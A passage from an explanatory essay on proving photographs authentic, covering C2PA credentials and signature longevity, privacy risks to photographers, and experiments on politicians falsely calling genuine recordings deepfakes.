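Even if every signer is honest and careful, signatures are safe only while certain mathematical problems remain too hard to solve. Anyone who could solve them could work out a private key from the public one and forge signatures.

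On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. According to the joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They aren't an immediate threat to the public, and they don't affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had backed the US government's call for everyone to move faster.

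The statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, so it is unclear whether any camera's signatures depend on them. Someone who could calculate a camera's private key could sign a new fake in that camera's name without a theft that anyone could notice. An archive could then no longer rely on a signature dated 2026 by itself, because someone might have forged it later.

An independent time stamp helps here too, because it shows that the signature existed before anyone could forge it. But a time stamp is itself a signature and can eventually be forged too, although C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, describes time-stamped signatures as something software can check indefinitely. An archive therefore has to get a new time stamp before the old method fails, using a newer method and covering the photograph, its manifest and the old time stamp together. Someone checking in 2050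 would start with the newest stamp, which might show that everything it covers already existed in 2027, when the older method was still sound. Innocent III's clerks did something similar when they copied the tattered privileges from Nonantula while they could still read most of them.

As with Nikon, the difficulty is finding a safe date. The joint statement points out that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing this research, and the two companies are keeping their exact discovery dates secret. If another group had found the same weaknesses two years ago, a forged signature might already be in an archive, and renewing its time stamp would only keep the forgery looking valid.

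The newer methods may have faults too. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The attack affected no system in use. Apple's double signature on Reference Images guards against such flaws because a forger would have to break both methods.

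An archive's own custody records don't weaken when the cryptography behind digital signatures does. If an archivist checked a signature in 2026 and recorded the result, that record is still evidence in 2050, provided the archive is honest.

### True pictures that nobody signed

An honest witness with a five-year-old phone can't produce a camera credential. Its absence does the witness almost no harm while most genuine pictures lack one, but the harm would grow as other people bought phones that produce them. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that systems which use C2PA data to judge trustworthiness can already count its absence against an item.

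Photographs taken before the first signing cameras have no signature from the moment of capture, and none can be added later. A library can scan a 1970s print in 2026, sign the scan and time-stamp it, but that shows only that the picture existed by 2026, when anyone could generate a convincing imitation. Better evidence is a copy or record of the picture from before image generators existed. A photograph printed in a surviving 1974 newspaper can't have come from an image generator, though a retoucher may have altered it.

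Digital snapshots from the 2000s and 2010s are harder to authenticate. Many were never printed, the dates in their files are easy to change, and the phones that took them are often gone. Anyone using one as evidence may have to rely on an old email or upload whose date a company's records can confirm, or on other people who remember the day it was taken.

### Proof that can expose the photographer

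Some people could sign their pictures but have good reason not to. Masnick (2026), on the technology site Techdirt, quotes a report by the human rights group WITNESS that describes a hypothetical documentary filmmaker whose distributors require software that supports Content Credentials. She entered her name, email address and country when she installed it, and by default the software attaches these details to every file she exports. The setting that stops this is in an advanced panel she has never opened. She films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition. She tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file contains her name.

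Removing the name from a manifest doesn't always protect the photographer. WITNESS describes how a government could collect the manifests of an activist photographer's published work and reconstruct months of movements from the places, times and device identifiers, even though each file reveals little on its own. Checking a picture can also leave a record of who looked at it.

WITNESS also worries that a government could require journalists to register with a national authority before their work can carry credentials. This would require no change to the C2PA standard. In the near term, the group thinks the more likely danger is a well-meaning regulator who mandates credentials without understanding them.

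The World Privacy Forum, which studies data governance, reaches similar conclusions from the technical documents. C2PA lets people remove some sensitive details, such as location, but not every kind of statement. In its assessment of possible harms, C2PA concedes that removed information "may still be accessible" in some cases, and that hostile governments could abuse the system. C2PA also wants people to be able to choose whether to disclose personal details, but the companies that build products can override that.

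Neither organisation opposes provenance data as such, and Gregory, who works at WITNESS, helped write the harm assessment. When a social media platform strips a file's metadata, including its credentials, it destroys an honest photographer's proof, but given the organisations' concerns, it may also accidentally protect the filmmaker.

Apple designed Reference Image partly to meet this objection, which is why every picture carries the same signature. Apple says it can also revoke a fraudulent picture without revealing who took it. Gregory credits Apple for proving that a photograph is real without tying that proof to a person's identity.

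This is a strong reply for anyone who owns the right phone and has already turned the feature on, but a person who starts taking pictures when police charge a crowd may not think to turn it on.

Apple's design also creates a conflict between proving a picture is real and protecting other people's privacy. Someone who blurs a protester's face before posting a picture can't publish the Reference Image as proof without revealing the face.

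An institution can vouch for a recording when the file itself can't show that it is authentic. The press freedom group could talk to the filmmaker in confidence, check the clip against other evidence, delete her details and publish it under its own name. Viewers would then rely on the group's reputation, and the filmmaker would rely on the group to keep her identity secret.

### Calling true evidence fake

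A recording with no proof of origin is also easier for its subject to deny. In 2019 the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of such denials the "liar's dividend". They argued that it grows as the public learns about deepfakes, because the denials become more plausible.

People don't need advanced technology to dismiss real material as fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) recalls that in 2017 Spain's foreign minister dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos". An American mayor, Jim Fouts, called recordings of his offensive remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them. False suspicion can also do harm when the accuser isn't the person on the recording. In Gabon, an allegation that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped spur a failed coup.

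Even a justified complaint about fakes can cast doubt on genuine recordings. After the Paris riots of October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign politicians of amplifying AI-generated images. Fake pictures of the riots did exist, including the one of the elderly couple. But Popular AI (2026) points out in a newsletter article, *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, that he didn't say which images he meant, so anyone who disliked a genuine recording could suppose he meant that one.

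### Do false claims of fakery work?

Schiff and colleagues tested the liar's dividend in five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some watched the video and others read a transcript, and two of the experiments included both formats. Some participants then saw an invented reply in which the politician either stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more or blamed political opponents for spreading lies. The researchers compared these participants' support for the politician with that of participants who saw no reply.

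| False reply | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can tell what's true" | +0.19 | +0.24 | no clear gain | no clear gain |
| "My opponents are behind this" | +0.15 | +0.21 | no clear gain | +0.14 |

The numbers are standard deviations of support. In 2021, about 44% of people who read a transcript and saw no reply opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a false claim that it was misinformation. In another experiment, politicians had more support after the lie than after an apology, and at least as much as after a plain denial.

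So the dividend was real for text but mostly missing for video. This fits Rini's view that recordings have an authority that testimony lacks, at least in 2021 and 2022. The wording of the replies may explain part of the difference. A politician accused in print only had to deny the story, whereas one caught on video had to make the bolder claim that the video was a deepfake.

The lie also seems to work in a less obvious way than Chesney and Citron's argument suggests, since support rose but belief in the scandal didn't consistently fall. Some supporters may have cared more about having a reason to stay loyal than about knowing what had happened.

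Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that politicians could benefit from falsely calling a genuine video a deepfake. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, and asked them to imagine seeing it with a claim that the politician was drunk. Half then read a false statement that the video was a deepfake, and half read an apology. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they lied, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised.

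The gap is large, but the comparison was with an apology, which amounts to a confession. Some of the gap may come from the apology lowering the politicians' ratings, and without a group that saw no reply, the two effects can't be separated. Grohmann and colleagues also estimated that 0.20 points of the 1.22-point gap, about a sixth, came from participants believing that the video was manipulated.

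Even so, the false claim changed what people thought of the recording. Participants rated how much the video had been manipulated on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant undecided. For one politician, the average rose from 4.09 after the apology to 5.21 after the lie, and for the other it rose from 3.32 to 4.12. Most of these viewers had never seen the clips, whereas respondents found half of Schiff and colleagues' videos at least somewhat familiar. That familiarity may have made those videos harder to discredit.

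The two studies therefore leave it uncertain how strong the dividend for video is now. Between Schiff and colleagues' two video experiments, the share of people who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. It has probably fallen further since, and video has become far easier to fake. Both changes should make the excuse more believable.

### What warnings do to real recordings

If awareness of deepfakes makes it easier to pass off real recordings as fake, warning the public has a downside. In experiments by John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022), whose work Schiff and colleagues cite, general warnings about deepfakes made people more likely to dismiss the political videos they watched, including real ones. Grohmann and colleagues cite two other studies that suggest people who are alert to misinformation also find accurate information less credible.

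The damage may be limited. A politician's false claim did not lower people's general trust in the media in either Schiff and colleagues' experiments or Grohmann and colleagues'. The German participants who thought the real video was manipulated did trust the media somewhat less, but they may have distrusted it before the experiment. An experiment that tests one false claim can't measure the effect of hundreds of them over several years.

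A warning about a specific item, by contrast, gives people no reason to doubt anything else. But Clark and Lewandowsky found that a deepfaked confession still influenced people who had been told it was fake.

### Which mistake costs more

A viewer can mistakenly believe a fake or doubt something true. Which mistake is more common depends heavily on how many fakes there are, and estimates differ a lot. In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, Hany Farid, a leading expert on manipulated media, estimates that half of widely viewed online content is fake. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined recommended posts by hand and found that about 11% of those on subjects such as war and the police were deepfakes.

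The table combines both figures with results from Tan and colleagues' test of evidence photographs, in which lay viewers caught 65.4% of the synthetic pictures and wrongly flagged 35.8% of the real ones. It shows the mistakes per 100 pictures for someone who believes everything and for someone who doubts whatever looks fake.

| Share of pictures that are fake | Believes everything | Doubts whatever looks fake |
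|---|---|---|
| 11% | 11 fakes believed | 4 fakes believed, 32 real pictures doubted |
| 50% | 50 fakes believed | 17 fakes believed, 18 real pictures doubted |

If believing a fake is as bad as doubting a real picture, judging pictures by eye is better than believing them all only when more than about 35% are fake. If believing a fake is five times as bad, the threshold drops to about 10%.

Believing a fake and doubting something real are seldom equally harmful, and which is worse depends on the decision. Someone who gets a voice message from a relative asking for money may lose their savings by believing a fake, while doubting a real message only means making a phone call. For Network Rail, doubting a real picture would have been worse. If sending a train onto a broken bridge would be ten thousand times as bad as stopping traffic for an hour and a half, Network Rail should stop the trains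 whenever the chance of a collapse is above one in ten thousand. It was right to act on the Carlisle Bridge picture even though the picture was false.

Believing a fake usually harms the person it depicts or the group it blames, while doubting a true recording harms the person who made it and protects anyone whose wrongdoing it shows. When a bystander films police beating somebody, viewers who dismiss the video because anything could be AI are unintentionally helping the police.

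Viewers can avoid both mistakes by waiting. Holding off for an hour before sharing a picture usually does little harm, and it isn't the same as declaring the picture fake, which needs its own evidence. Asking for that evidence can work. In another experiment by Schiff and colleagues, a fact-check of the politician's false claim eliminated the benefit of lying. But a fact-checker needs something to check the recording against, and a lone witness with an old phone may have nothing more to give.
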